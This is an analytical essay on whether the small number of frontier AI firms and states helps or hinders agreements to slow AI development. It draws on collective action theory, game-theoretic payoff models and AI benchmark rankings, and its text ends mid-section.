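# Whether the small number of frontier AI actors eases or hinders cooperation

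## Who can build frontier AI and what they would have to agree on

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few organisations can afford to build them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading cluster of training chips would cost about $5.7 billion in 2026 and more than $20 billion in 2028. The firms that spend this much are nearly all American or Chinese. Governments and researchers worry about what these systems may do, from helping attackers write cyber-weapons to escaping human control, so people keep proposing a joint slowdown.

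Theorists disagree about whether having few parties makes such a deal easier or harder to reach. Some argue that small groups cooperate well because each member's contribution matters, the others soon notice cheating, and three parties need less bargaining than thirty. Others argue that a few rivals competing for a large prize watch each other's gains, and that each can demand concessions for joining because the agreement is worth little without that party.

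Suppose three laboratories have best models that are a few months apart. Each thinks safety work needs more time than the current pace allows, and each would delay its next large training run by six months if the other two did the same. This would be a restraint agreement, in which the parties limit the speed, scale or kind of AI development on condition that others do too. Two governments could make the same agreement on behalf of the firms in their jurisdictions. If all the parties would prefer the slower pace, why would they not adopt it?

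### The incentive to let others slow down

The extra safety from a slowdown is a public good, a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they contributed to it. If two of the laboratories slow down and a serious accident becomes less likely, the third is safer too, and it can keep training. Enjoying a public good without contributing to it is called free riding.

Some invented numbers make the problem plain. Say that slowing down costs a laboratory 6, in lost revenue and lost position, and that each laboratory that slows down produces a safety benefit worth 4 to every one of the three, itself included. One laboratory then faces these payoffs:

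| | Neither of the others slows | One of the others slows | Both of the others slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| It slows down | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| It carries on | 0 | 4 | 8 |

In every column the bottom row is higher by 2, so a laboratory gains by carrying on whatever it expects its rivals to do. All three therefore carry on, and each gets 0 instead of the 6 it would get if all three slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a best choice that does not depend on the others, but all do worse when everyone makes that choice than if they had cooperated. The first two columns alone give the game between two governments. Both carry on and get 0, though each would get 2 if both slowed down.

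Let *b* be the benefit that one member's restraint gives to each member, *c* what the restrained member gives up, and *n* the number of members. In general, the dilemma exists whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, that is, when a member gives up more through restraint than it gets back, but less than the whole group gains. A member gains *c* − *b* by free riding, regardless of *n*.

In the game as the table presents it, the number of players doesn't change what a selfish player does. Two players free ride for the same reason as three hundred. Anyone who claims that small numbers help or hurt has to point to something the table leaves out. The players might meet again and be able to retaliate. One laboratory might gain more from its own restraint than it loses, in which case it will slow down alone. Mancur Olson, the economist who founded the theory of collective action, called a group with such a member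 privileged. Or two laboratories might be able to bind each other and both gain even if the third free rides, which makes the pair a k-group.

The table also assumes that the benefits add up, which may not be true for AI. If one laboratory racing alone is enough to cause the accident, restraint by the other two does little to prevent it, and the middle column overstates the benefit. Much then depends on who the actors are and whether the agreement leaves any of them out.

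### Firms

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, stands at 150 on this scale, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A distance in points therefore converts roughly into a distance in time. In the data of 1 September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads at 162.5. Counting each firm by its best model gives the following:

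| Allowed distance from the leader | In time, at 14 points a year | Firms inside | Firms added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | under a month | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 6 points | about 5 months | 4 | Moonshot, Google DeepMind |
| 7 points | 6 months | 6 | Alibaba, xAI |
| 8 points | about 7 months | 8 | DeepSeek, Meta |
| 14 points | a year | 10 | Z.ai, Thinking Machines |

The number of firms that would have to agree depends on how far behind the leader a firm can be and still count as frontier. The first row includes only two firms. A cutoff of six months includes six, and a cutoff of seven months includes eight, five of them American and three Chinese.

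The order of the middle rows is uncertain, because the six firms from Moonshot to Meta lie within 2.2 points of one another and Epoch's 90% intervals for their models are between 3.6 and 5 points wide. A safer reading is that two firms lead, six are about half a year behind them, and a couple of others are some months behind those six. Epoch AI also notes that highly specialised models may get low scores even when they are very capable in their own field. A deal about cyber-attack capabilities might therefore need a different list of firms. The index also has no score for a model that a firm keeps for its own use without publishing any results.

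The ranking of laboratories also changes quickly. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, and no later model has led for nearly as long. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. On 4 September 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, ranked Google seventh among laboratories, behind Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Moonshot, Z.ai and the two leaders. Google was third, eight points behind Anthropic, on a new version of that index launched on 27 October. Within three weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place and lost it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Part of Google's rise may come from the change of test, but a pact between the top three laboratories of early September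 would have left out a firm that led the field before the end of November.

### States

The group is smaller when counted by government. Abecassis and colleagues, in an estimate published in November 2025, put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. On these figures, the US and Chinese governments have about 90% of that capacity under their jurisdiction. The researchers also give the October 2025 stock in units of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip: about 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 members combined.

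One could even argue that only one state, the United States, is at the frontier. Every model that has topped Epoch AI's index since 2023 was American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. But computing capacity is a poor guide to who can come close. China has 15% of the hardware, yet it is home to three of the eight firms within eight points of the leader. Abecassis and colleagues make a similar point about DeepSeek and the French firm Mistral, which came close to the frontier on much smaller budgets. They conclude that middle-sized economies could pool their resources to build a frontier laboratory, which would add a third contender to the United States and China.

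The counts of firms and states overlap because the firms are based in those states. If the United States passed a law binding its five firms, and China did the same for its three, only two parties would have to agree instead of eight. But those two parties would be governments, which would also have to consider their militaries and their wider rivalry, and the firms would become lobbies within each country.

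### Suppliers

Firms and states that can stop others from building frontier AI also count as frontier actors, even if they build none themselves, and this group is the smallest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip industry with the nuclear industry. The states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate export controls on goods with both civil and nuclear-weapons uses, and each of these goods has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. The chokepoints Belfield names include silicon wafers, chip design software, advanced optics, and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The companies that supply these are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He thinks reports from only six companies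 (Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a register of where advanced chips go.

Suppliers keep their leverage over the laboratories because chips go out of date within a few years, and a laboratory that cannot buy the next generation falls behind. But a supplier cannot slow down the chips it has already sold. The leverage also depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his case. The suppliers are few and well placed to stop the race, but they have less reason than almost anyone to want to, because they earn high margins from it.

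### Open weights, and why "few" needs a date

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. Nobody can recall them after release. A given capability is therefore limited to a few actors for roughly as long as it takes an open-weight model to match the best closed one.

Open-weight models now trail the best closed models by four to five months on Epoch's index. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis listed in September as one of the two leading open-weight models, came out in July 2026 with a score of 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was the first closed model to score as high, in early March, and the trend line had reached that level in February. The uncertainty is large because the 90% interval for Kimi K3's score covers about four months of progress. In 2025, Abecassis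 and colleagues cited a lag of three months for some capabilities and more than six months for released open models in general.

The lag also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Private questions are harder to train for, which suggests that the public ones had inflated the open models' scores. Even 12 points understated the gap, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights of the model in question, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two best models that people could download scored 32 against the leader's 58, as the journalist 杨 (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, though one of them, from DeepSeek, beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the index's coding test. Moonshot released its weights soon afterwards, and PYMNTS's *Open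 Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* described the gap as narrowing again.

The number of firms an agreement would have to include depends on the capability level it covers and the date. In August 2025, only OpenAI had a model at 150 on Epoch's index. In April 2026, Moonshot published the weights of a model that scored 151. By the end of August 2026, ten firms had passed 150.

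If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in September 2026 to go no further, and everyone else had kept gaining 14 points a year, all six firms in the pack would have caught up in under seven months. This estimate is rough, because they might well have progressed more slowly without a leader to learn from. But it suggests that the two firms could pause for a few weeks on their own, while a year-long pause would need other firms to agree as well.

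### What the agreement would cover

The payoff table is a good model of agreements to limit the speed or scale of development. Laboratories could also make less demanding agreements, and the number of parties would affect those differently.

Frontier AI developers could share safety research. A laboratory that has found a better way to test or control its models has already done the work and uses the result itself, so its own benefit may exceed what it loses by publishing. In the notation above, *c* is then smaller than *b*, and there is no dilemma. More members help, because each adds results, and a laboratory that stays out does not reduce what the others gain. The obstacle is secrecy, because a paper on how to control a model may reveal how the model works.

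Common testing standards are mostly a coordination problem. Each laboratory wants everyone to use the same tests, but prefers the ones its own models pass. With more parties, agreeing on the text takes longer. Once customers and regulators expect a particular test, though, a firm that drops it loses business, so the standard needs less policing than a limit does. Belfield also expects complying with rules of this sort to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a model. This reasoning does not apply to a standard that can block or delay a release, because such a standard limits speed.

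Agreements that set true limits bring back the full dilemma, and they have to include every actor that could reach the limit while the agreement is in force. A long agreement would need most of the ten firms, both governments, and some way of dealing with open weights. The agreements that would change the pace of AI most are therefore the ones that require the most actors.

### Few actors, opposed interests

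Even two parties, the fewest an agreement can have, may have nothing to agree on. In the first two columns of the table, each government gets 2 if both slow down and 0 if both carry on, but the lead is zero either way. If each government cares only about its lead over the other, neither gains from both slowing down, even though the number of players and the underlying payoffs are the same. Real governments care about both how well they do and how far ahead they are, and the weight they give each determines how much room there is for a deal.

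The number of actors and the conflict between them therefore affect cooperation separately, and in AI they have opposite effects. The two states with most of the computing power, the United States and China, are rivals. Belfield thought an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to the chip export controls, and Western fears of espionage. The governments that control chokepoints in the chip supply chain are more numerous, but they are allies and have acted together. The United States imposed its controls on advanced chips largely alone in October 2022, and other supplier states later joined. In this one case, five allied governments found it easier to cooperate than two rivals did, though American pressure played a part. Their agreement to keep the best chips from China also added to the conflict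 between China and the United States.

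## Collective action theory: when one member or a few will act for the group

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that even without rivalry, a group whose members all want the same thing often won't act to get it, because each member would rather free ride. Social scientists had long assumed that such groups would act. Olson made an exception for some small groups. The belief that a handful of AI developers should cooperate more easily than a crowd owes much to this exception, but the exception depends on a condition about costs and benefits, which the number of members affects only indirectly.

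### When one member pays for everyone

Let *C* be the cost of a public good, *V* its value to the whole group, and *F* one member's share of that value. The member gets *FV*, so it gains from covering the full cost when *FV* is greater than *C*. Olson writes this condition as *F* > *C*/*V*, and a member that meets it will provide the good alone.

In the example of the three laboratories, slowing down costs a laboratory 6 and gives each of the three a benefit of 4, so the group's gain, *V*, is 12 and each laboratory's share is a third. The cost is half of *V*, which is more than any laboratory's share, so none slows down alone. If one laboratory sells mainly to hospitals and banks, which would leave after a serious accident, its own slowdown might be worth 7 to it instead of 4. *V* would then be 15, this laboratory's share would be 7/15 (0.47), and the cost would be 6/15 (0.40) of *V*. The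 group would now be privileged, because this laboratory would slow down whatever the others did, and the other two would each gain 4 without slowing down.

Olson argued that group size matters because a member of a small group tends to get a larger share of the gain. Inequality matters for the same reason. Of two groups with the same number of members, he expected the more unequal one to be more likely to get its public good, because one of its members may want the good enough to provide it.

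The relevant inequality is in how much each member wants the good. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, but it wouldn't necessarily get three-quarters of the benefit from a slower race, and it might give up the most.

### Why small groups still provide too little

In the payoff table, a laboratory either slows down or doesn't, but most public goods can be provided in larger or smaller amounts. Olson showed that when a small group provides a public good, it usually provides too little.

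Suppose three laboratories would all benefit from published safety studies. The easiest study costs 1, the next 2, the next 3, and so on. Laboratory A values each study at 6, while B and C each value it at 4. A pays for every study that costs no more than 6, so it buys six. B and C buy none, because they already have those six and a seventh would cost 7. But each study is worth 14 to the three together, so the group as a whole should fund fourteen.

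| | Value of one study | Net gain if A alone pays for six | Net gain if all three share the cost of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| B | 4 | 24 | 26 |
| C | 4 | 24 | 26 |

When A pays alone, the laboratory that cares most about safety ends up with the smallest net gain. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant the word as a description, not a moral charge. He thought the same reasoning could help explain why large countries seem to pay more than their share for NATO and the United Nations.

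A could threaten to stop paying unless B and C contribute. Olson doubted such threats would work, because A would lose more than either B or C from every study it withheld.

The last column shows his remedy, dividing the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as its benefits. If A pays 6/14 of every study and the others pay 4/14 each, all three want to stop at the same point. Under any other division, someone wants to stop earlier. His example is a tenant farmer who shares the crop with the landlord but buys all the fertiliser, and so buys too little. The three laboratories would all gain from proportional sharing, but B and C would gain only 2 each, which gives them little reason to hurry. They would also have a reason to understate how much they value the studies.

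A privileged group can still end up with nothing. Each of these laboratories would pay for some studies if it expected the others to pay for none (B would buy four and come out 6 ahead). But each may wait for another to begin, because it could gain more that way. A, for example, would net 25 instead of 15 if B bought the first four. Olson admitted in a footnote that everyone might make the mistake of waiting, but thought it unlikely that they would do so permanently. At the AI frontier, even a temporary wait could lose much of the benefit, because most leads there have lasted three months or less, and studies of a model are worth much less once a stronger one has replaced it.

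### Groups in which nobody pays alone

Olson divides non-privileged groups by whether members notice one another's contributions. In an intermediate group, nobody gains enough to provide the good alone, but the group is small enough for members to tell whether others are contributing. In a latent group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone, so nobody reacts when it is missing. Latent groups do not get the good unless someone coerces the members or rewards those who contribute. Olson quotes David Hume's example of two neighbours who can agree to drain a shared meadow, where a thousand people could not.

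He gives three reasons why larger groups do worse. Each member's share of the gain is smaller. A few members are less likely to gain enough between them to cover the cost. And the group has to spend more on communication, bargaining and staff before it gets any of the good.

The two to ten firms at the AI frontier look like an intermediate group when the collective good is a slowdown. Olson says that theory can't predict in general whether members of such a group will contribute. A member may keep contributing for fear that the others will stop if it stops, or it may not. He is sure only that the group will need some coordination. His theory therefore gives a reason to think that a few laboratories *could* restrain themselves where thousands could not, but it doesn't predict that they will.

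Even this weaker claim depends on what the members can see. Olson defines noticeability by the information a group actually has. Laboratories see each other's products on the day of release, but may learn about a training run only months later or never. Three laboratories that cannot observe each other's training could behave much like a latent group.

Olson distinguishes between inclusive goods, which outsiders can enjoy without leaving less for the members, and exclusive goods, which are limited in supply. A tax cut won by lobbying is inclusive, so lobbyists welcome new members. A high price kept up by a cartel is exclusive, because every sale an outsider makes at that price is one the members can't make.

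The number of firms has a direct effect when the good is exclusive. A firm that cuts its output raises the price for the whole industry, so it gains only if its market share is large enough. Olson calculates that a firm with a quarter of all sales and no production costs will hold back output only if a 1% cut in industry output raises the price by at least 4%. With a thousand equal firms, the same cut would have to raise the price by at least 1,000%.

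Restraint in AI is partly an inclusive good and partly an exclusive one. The lower risk of accidents is inclusive, but customers who leave a laboratory that has slowed down may go to one that hasn't. Where many customers would switch, the laboratories want as few competitors as possible but need almost all of the remaining ones to join, because a single firm outside the agreement can keep expanding until it has taken the whole gain. The last firm to sign therefore has a strong bargaining position.

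### The smallest group that gains

A few members of a group may gain by cooperating even if the rest do nothing. This case lies between one member providing the good alone and every member contributing. The economist Thomas Schelling used the letter *k* for the smallest number of members who can gain this way. According to Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of graduate students' notes on Russell Hardin's book *Collective Action* (1982), Hardin took *k* to be the size of a subgroup that "just barely stands to benefit" from providing the good without outside help.

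Suppose that each contribution costs the contributor 1 and gives 0.4 to every member, the contributor included.

| Members contributing | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Three is the smallest number of contributors who come out ahead, so *k* is 3. In general, *k* is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of a contribution divided by the benefit it gives each member. In the slowdown example, this ratio is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5, so *k* is 2 and any two laboratories could gain by slowing down together. A privileged group is one in which *k* is 1.

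This shows when cooperation benefits its members, but not when it lasts. If one of the three contributors leaves and the other two continue, the one that left gets 0.8 instead of 0.2, because leaving always saves 1 and loses 0.4. The three may still stay together because the remaining two would each get −0.2, less than if nobody had contributed, and so would have good reason to stop as well. If they stop, the member that left gets 0, less than the 0.2 it would have got by staying. So a member stays only if it expects its exit to end the cooperation soon enough to matter.

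A fourth contributor makes everyone better off but weakens this threat. If one of four leaves, the other three still gain 0.2 each by carrying on, and the one that leaves gets 1.2 instead of 0.6. This is one reason economists who study treaties often find that stable coalitions are small.

### Hardin's objection

The table holds for a group of three, ten or three hundred, because *k* depends on the cost and benefit of a contribution, not on the number of members. According to Wikisum, Hardin objected that Olson had conflated two classifications, one by size (small, intermediate, large) and one by whether the group is privileged or latent. Small groups are often privileged and large ones often latent, but this isn't logically necessary.

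Olson supports Hardin here, conceding in a footnote that if a good costs the same when new people join, a member who would have paid for it in a small group would still pay in a group of millions. He dismisses the case as trivial in practice because the goods that large groups want usually cost far more than one member's benefit, but it is the normal case for AI safety. A published method for testing models costs no more to produce when ten laboratories use it than when three do, and neither does the safety that comes from one laboratory's slowdown. Adding laboratories also doesn't reduce what each one gets, as it would if they were dividing a fixed sum.

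Group size still matters, though in a different way from the one Olson stressed. If *k* is 3 and the group has three members, each can see that nothing will happen unless it takes part. A group of ten contains 120 possible trios, so each member can hope that a trio without it will do the work. Organising costs also rise with group size, as Olson said. For any proposed agreement on frontier AI, the useful questions are therefore how many actors would gain from it even if everyone else stayed out, and whether those actors can find each other and agree.

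### Can a few states replace one dominant state?

Scholars of international relations argued about a version of this question for two decades. They started from hegemonic stability theory, which holds that the world economy stays open and stable only when one state is far more powerful than the rest. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, trace the theory to two periods of unusually open trade, the late 1800s, when Britain was dominant, and the mid-1900s, when the United States was. In 1973 the economist Charles Kindleberger put the theory in Olson's terms. He argued that stability was a public good, and that the world needed one state with the interest and the means to supply it. States would therefore have stability only if they were a privileged group.

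As Stone and colleagues recount, Robert Keohane replied in 1984 that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time can keep cooperating after the dominant state declines. He also saw international institutions as a legacy of the dominant state that makes later cooperation easier.

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a benevolent version of hegemonic stability theory, in which a leader supplies the good itself, from a coercive one, in which the leader makes others contribute. Both versions assume that the goods are public and that states cannot act collectively, and Snidal thought the second assumption was probably wrong. He used simple formal models to show that a dominant state's decline can make the group as a whole better off and the division of benefits fairer.

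The example of the safety studies shows how this can happen. Suppose A, B and C are now states, and A values each study at 10 while B and C value each at 2. A pays for ten studies, and B and C get 20 each for free. If the three shared the cost of 14 studies in proportion to their benefits, B and C would get only 13 each after paying their share, so they refuse. If A's interest then falls to 6 and theirs rises to 4, all three prefer sharing, as the earlier table showed. The number of studies rises from ten to 14, and the group's total net gain rises from 85 to 91. The leader's decline therefore makes the best outcome easier to reach, but it also makes the fallback worse, because if the three fail to agree, A pays for only six studies and the total net gain falls to 63.

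Gowa (1989) argued in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that the critics overstated their case. She held that the assumptions they attacked reflected real obstacles, since each state's best choice depends on what the others do and each knows things the others don't. She thought the theory's biggest flaw was that it ignored the politics of trade between states with no government above them.

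Stone and colleagues report that tests of the theory on trade have given mixed results, so history has not settled whether a few states can take the place of one. In theory they can, if they are able to keep an agreement among themselves. Olson's theory of intermediate groups leaves open whether they are able to.

Stone and colleagues also ask which states cooperate and how much, rather than only whether they do. In their model, the leading state decides whom to include and how much effort to demand, and the others contribute or free ride in each period. Heavy demands drive out small states, whose efforts make little difference even to themselves. A very strong leader therefore ends up with a narrow coalition that contributes a lot, and also builds institutions, whereas a weaker leader gathers a broad coalition that contributes little. Participation generally increases as the leader declines.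 The leader can also ask for more when the same total wealth is divided among fewer, larger partners, which is one reason to think small numbers help cooperation.

By this reasoning, a United States well ahead in AI would form a strict club with a few capable allies, while one only slightly ahead would settle for a broad agreement with few requirements. In the model, a state that stays out only fails to contribute, but a state that stays out of an agreement to limit AI may undo everyone else's work.

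### Research, standards and limits

In the cases so far, each contribution adds to a total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that individual efforts can combine to provide public goods in other ways. For weakest-link goods, the group gets only the smallest contribution. His example is a low island where each citizen builds the dike on their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest section. For best-shot goods, only the largest contribution counts.

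In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer expected free riding to be most common with best-shot goods, where one good effort makes the others unnecessary, and least common with weakest-link goods, where a member who shirks lowers the level of the good for everyone, including itself. Their experiments, in which players moved one after another, strongly confirmed this.

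In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the same three categories to AI. The agreements described earlier, on research sharing, common tests and limits to development, fall into different categories.

A breakthrough in safety research is a best-shot good. Blomquist and colleagues give as examples formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has some property) and methods that keep models reliable in unfamiliar conditions. One rich laboratory could make the discovery and publish it for all. This fits Olson's privileged group well, and the number of other laboratories matters little. Free riding by the others does no harm as long as the one laboratory does the work.

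The main difficulty is that safety research often improves capabilities too. Tools for understanding what happens inside a model help people oversee it, but they also help people make it more powerful. A laboratory that publishes such work helps its rivals, which gives it a reason not to publish. Blomquist and colleagues think some safety work can be separated from capabilities, such as testing protocols, tools that detect harmful output, and procedures for responding to incidents. This is the work that a single laboratory is most likely to give away.

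Writing a common test is a summation good, since each participant adds expertise and test cases. Applying it is closer to a weakest-link good, because developers can move to wherever the rules are lightest. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may act as a privileged group by setting and enforcing standards for their own reasons while others benefit. They add that powers acting separately may also intensify the race, which would cancel some of the benefit.

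Whether restraint is a summation good or a weakest-link good depends on how dangerous a single unrestrained laboratory is. Suppose each laboratory that keeps racing has its own independent chance of causing a disaster.

| Laboratories still racing | Risk of disaster if each has a 10% chance | Risk of disaster if each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 19% | 99% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
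| 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, each laboratory that stops lowers the risk by 8 to 10 percentage points, whatever the others do. These reductions nearly add up, so a *k*-group can achieve something even if one laboratory stays out. In the right-hand column, the first two laboratories to stop lower the risk by less than 10 points together, and the last one lowers it by 90. The more dangerous people think a single racing laboratory is, the less useful they should consider a partial agreement.

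A privileged group cannot provide this second kind of restraint. Even a laboratory that values safety enough to bear the full burden of slowing down can only slow itself. It would have to pay the others to stop or force them to. A state that controls an essential part of the chip supply could act as Snidal's coercive leader and impose limits on laboratories that never agreed to them, in which case one actor's effort might be enough. But that state would also have to restrain its own laboratories, and it may well prefer to hold back its rivals while its own laboratories keep going.

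### Is responsible development a collective action problem?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, argued that responsible AI development may be a collective action problem. It defines responsible development as testing systems properly, delaying or abandoning those that fail, and keeping the risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate. If speed wins customers, a company can gain an advantage by spending less on safety. Its competitors then cut back to keep pace, and all of them end up in roughly the same competitive positions with more dangerous products.

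"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five things that make a company more likely to cooperate: trusting the others to cooperate, gaining more when everyone cooperates, losing less when it cooperates alone, gaining less by taking advantage of others, and losing more when nobody cooperates. Given how likely the others are to cooperate, the company should do so when its expected payoff from cooperating is higher than from defecting.

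Trust helps more with some kinds of goods than with others. In the two-government version of the slowdown game, a government's payoff is 2 higher if it carries on than if it slows down, whatever the other does, so each would carry on even if it were certain the other would slow down. Only changing the payoffs helps, for example through fines or liability for accidents.

If restraint is a weakest-link good, the calculation is different. Suppose each party still loses 6 by slowing down, but gains 12 if everyone slows down and nothing otherwise. A party that is sure of the others will now slow down, because it ends up with 6 instead of 0. A party that is unsure will slow down if it thinks the chance that *all* the others will do so is above one half. With two parties, each must therefore be more than 50% sure of the other. If the parties decide independently, each must be about 71% sure of each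 of the others when there are three parties, and about 91% sure when there are eight, the number of firms within eight points of the leader on Epoch AI's index. No party can gain by free riding, but each additional party is another that might not slow down. Having few parties therefore helps a great deal, as would having two governments that could each guarantee their own firms' restraint.

This result is fragile because it assumes that a lone racer gains nothing by racing and that everyone sees the same danger. If being the only laboratory still racing were worth more than 6 to it, a laboratory would again be tempted to race, even with perfect trust. Askell and colleagues note that a company which thinks the risks are small will see less to lose by defecting, and that more cautious companies, knowing this, will trust it less.

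Their model has only two companies, so it doesn't vary the number of companies. They expect frontrunners to cooperate less when the race is close, since a small cut in safety could be enough to change who is ahead. A leader with a large lead has less reason to give up safety for speed. This counts against the idea that cooperation is always easier in a smaller group. In the September 2026 data, the smallest group at the frontier was Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models were within a point of each other.

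Askell and colleagues limit their argument to the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better. They say customers, courts and regulators already reward some safety, which is why drug companies don't race to the bottom. They also model cooperation as all or nothing and assume that each company can see what the other has done.

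By their definition, a collective action problem also requires that every party prefer mutual care to a mutual race. A laboratory that expects to win, and cares more about winning than about the added risk, does not have this preference. Neither does a government that cares only about its lead. More trust between such actors would change nothing, because they do not jointly want mutual care.

Where the common interest does exist, Askell and colleagues think that modeling the situation as a game played once makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are. Companies that meet again can retaliate against a defector, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to the weakest-link game, where companies will cooperate if they are confident that the others will. But they warn that if AI progress is fast enough for one round to decide the outcome, there may be no later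 round in which to retaliate.

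## Repeated games and bargaining theory: detection, relative gains and holdouts

Laboratories or governments that deal with each other year after year can deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone cheats. The threat works only if they agree on terms, notice breaches and punish them. The number of parties affects each of these steps differently.

### Retaliation in small and large groups

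*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) opened a set of essays in *World Politics* on how states cooperate when no government stands above them. It gave three reasons why cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows.

Finding out what everyone wants and writing it down takes more work as the number of actors grows. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments had to settle, with the crisis of 1914, which involved many more. Two actors form one pair, five form 10 pairs, and the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. With a single treaty, they don't have to negotiate a separate deal for every pair, but each pair can still disagree over it.

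A larger group is also more likely to include a member that cares little about the future, can't tell cooperation from cheating, or is too disorganised internally to retaliate. If each actor has a 5% chance of being unreliable in one of these ways, a group of two has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a group of ten about a 40% chance.

The last reason is that punishment becomes hard to aim at the cheat alone. When two players use tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, only the cheat and the punisher suffer. Oye imagines 20 prisoners, any one of whom can get all the others convicted by confessing. A prisoner who confesses to punish an earlier confession also hurts 18 people who did nothing wrong, and they may retaliate.

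In the closing essay, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane similarly argued that reciprocity works when players can identify cheats, can direct punishment at them, and have enough incentive to do so. In a large group, each member may leave the punishing to someone else.

If a laboratory breaks a slowdown agreement, the others' obvious response is to speed up too, which makes everyone less safe, including the laboratories that complied. Cutting off the violator's chip supply would punish only the violator, but governments and suppliers can do that and laboratories can't. A deal between governments may therefore be easier to enforce than one between firms, even if the number of parties is the same.

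### How patient the members must be

Economists usually use a model of a price cartel to study how the number of participants affects punishment. Suppose *n* equal firms agree to charge a high price and split a monthly profit of 1, so each earns 1/*n*. A firm that secretly charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns 1 for a month. The others then find out, and a price war permanently eliminates everyone's profit.

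Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the value a firm puts on a payoff next month compared with the same payoff now. It is low if the firm is impatient or thinks the market may not last. A firm that keeps to the agreement gets 1/*n* + δ/*n* + δ²/*n* and so on, which adds up to 1/(*n*(1 − δ)). A firm that cheats gets 1. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good when

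δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

| Firms in the cartel | Each firm's share of the profit | Lowest discount factor that sustains the cartel | Longest detection lag the cartel survives if δ is 0.95 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 13 months |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 7 months |
| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 4 months |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 2 months |

A firm in a larger cartel earns less by keeping to the agreement, but could still take the whole market by cheating. In laboratory experiments, pairs also collude more readily than larger groups.

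The last column allows for a longer detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery. Each additional month gives the cheating firm another month of the whole profit and delays punishment, so firms must be more patient to resist cheating. A long lag can cancel the advantage of having few firms. Two firms that take seven months to notice a breach need a discount factor of about 0.91, slightly more than ten firms that notice within one month.

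The cartel model fits restraint in AI only to the extent that a cheat can take its rivals' customers. If the benefit is instead a lower accident risk, which everyone shares, the effect of numbers reverses and larger groups can sustain cooperation more easily. In the slowdown game, restraint costs a laboratory 6 and gives every laboratory 4. Suppose that after the first breach, all laboratories permanently abandon restraint. The lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation is then 0.5 for two laboratories, 0.25 for three and 0.06 for ten. It falls because a cheat in a larger group loses the benefit of more laboratories' restraint.

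Small numbers help here mainly by making the threat of punishment credible. With two laboratories, the honest one would lose 2 per round by slowing down alone, so it will speed up again. The threat is less believable when the remaining members would still gain by continuing to cooperate, as nine laboratories would, and as the four contributors would in the earlier example.

### What a rival can see

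A rival can observe some parts of AI development better than others. A large data centre takes months to build, shows up on satellite images and needs as much electricity as a town. Advanced chips come from a few companies that know who bought them. If an agreement limited chips or data centres, rivals could therefore detect a breach fairly quickly.

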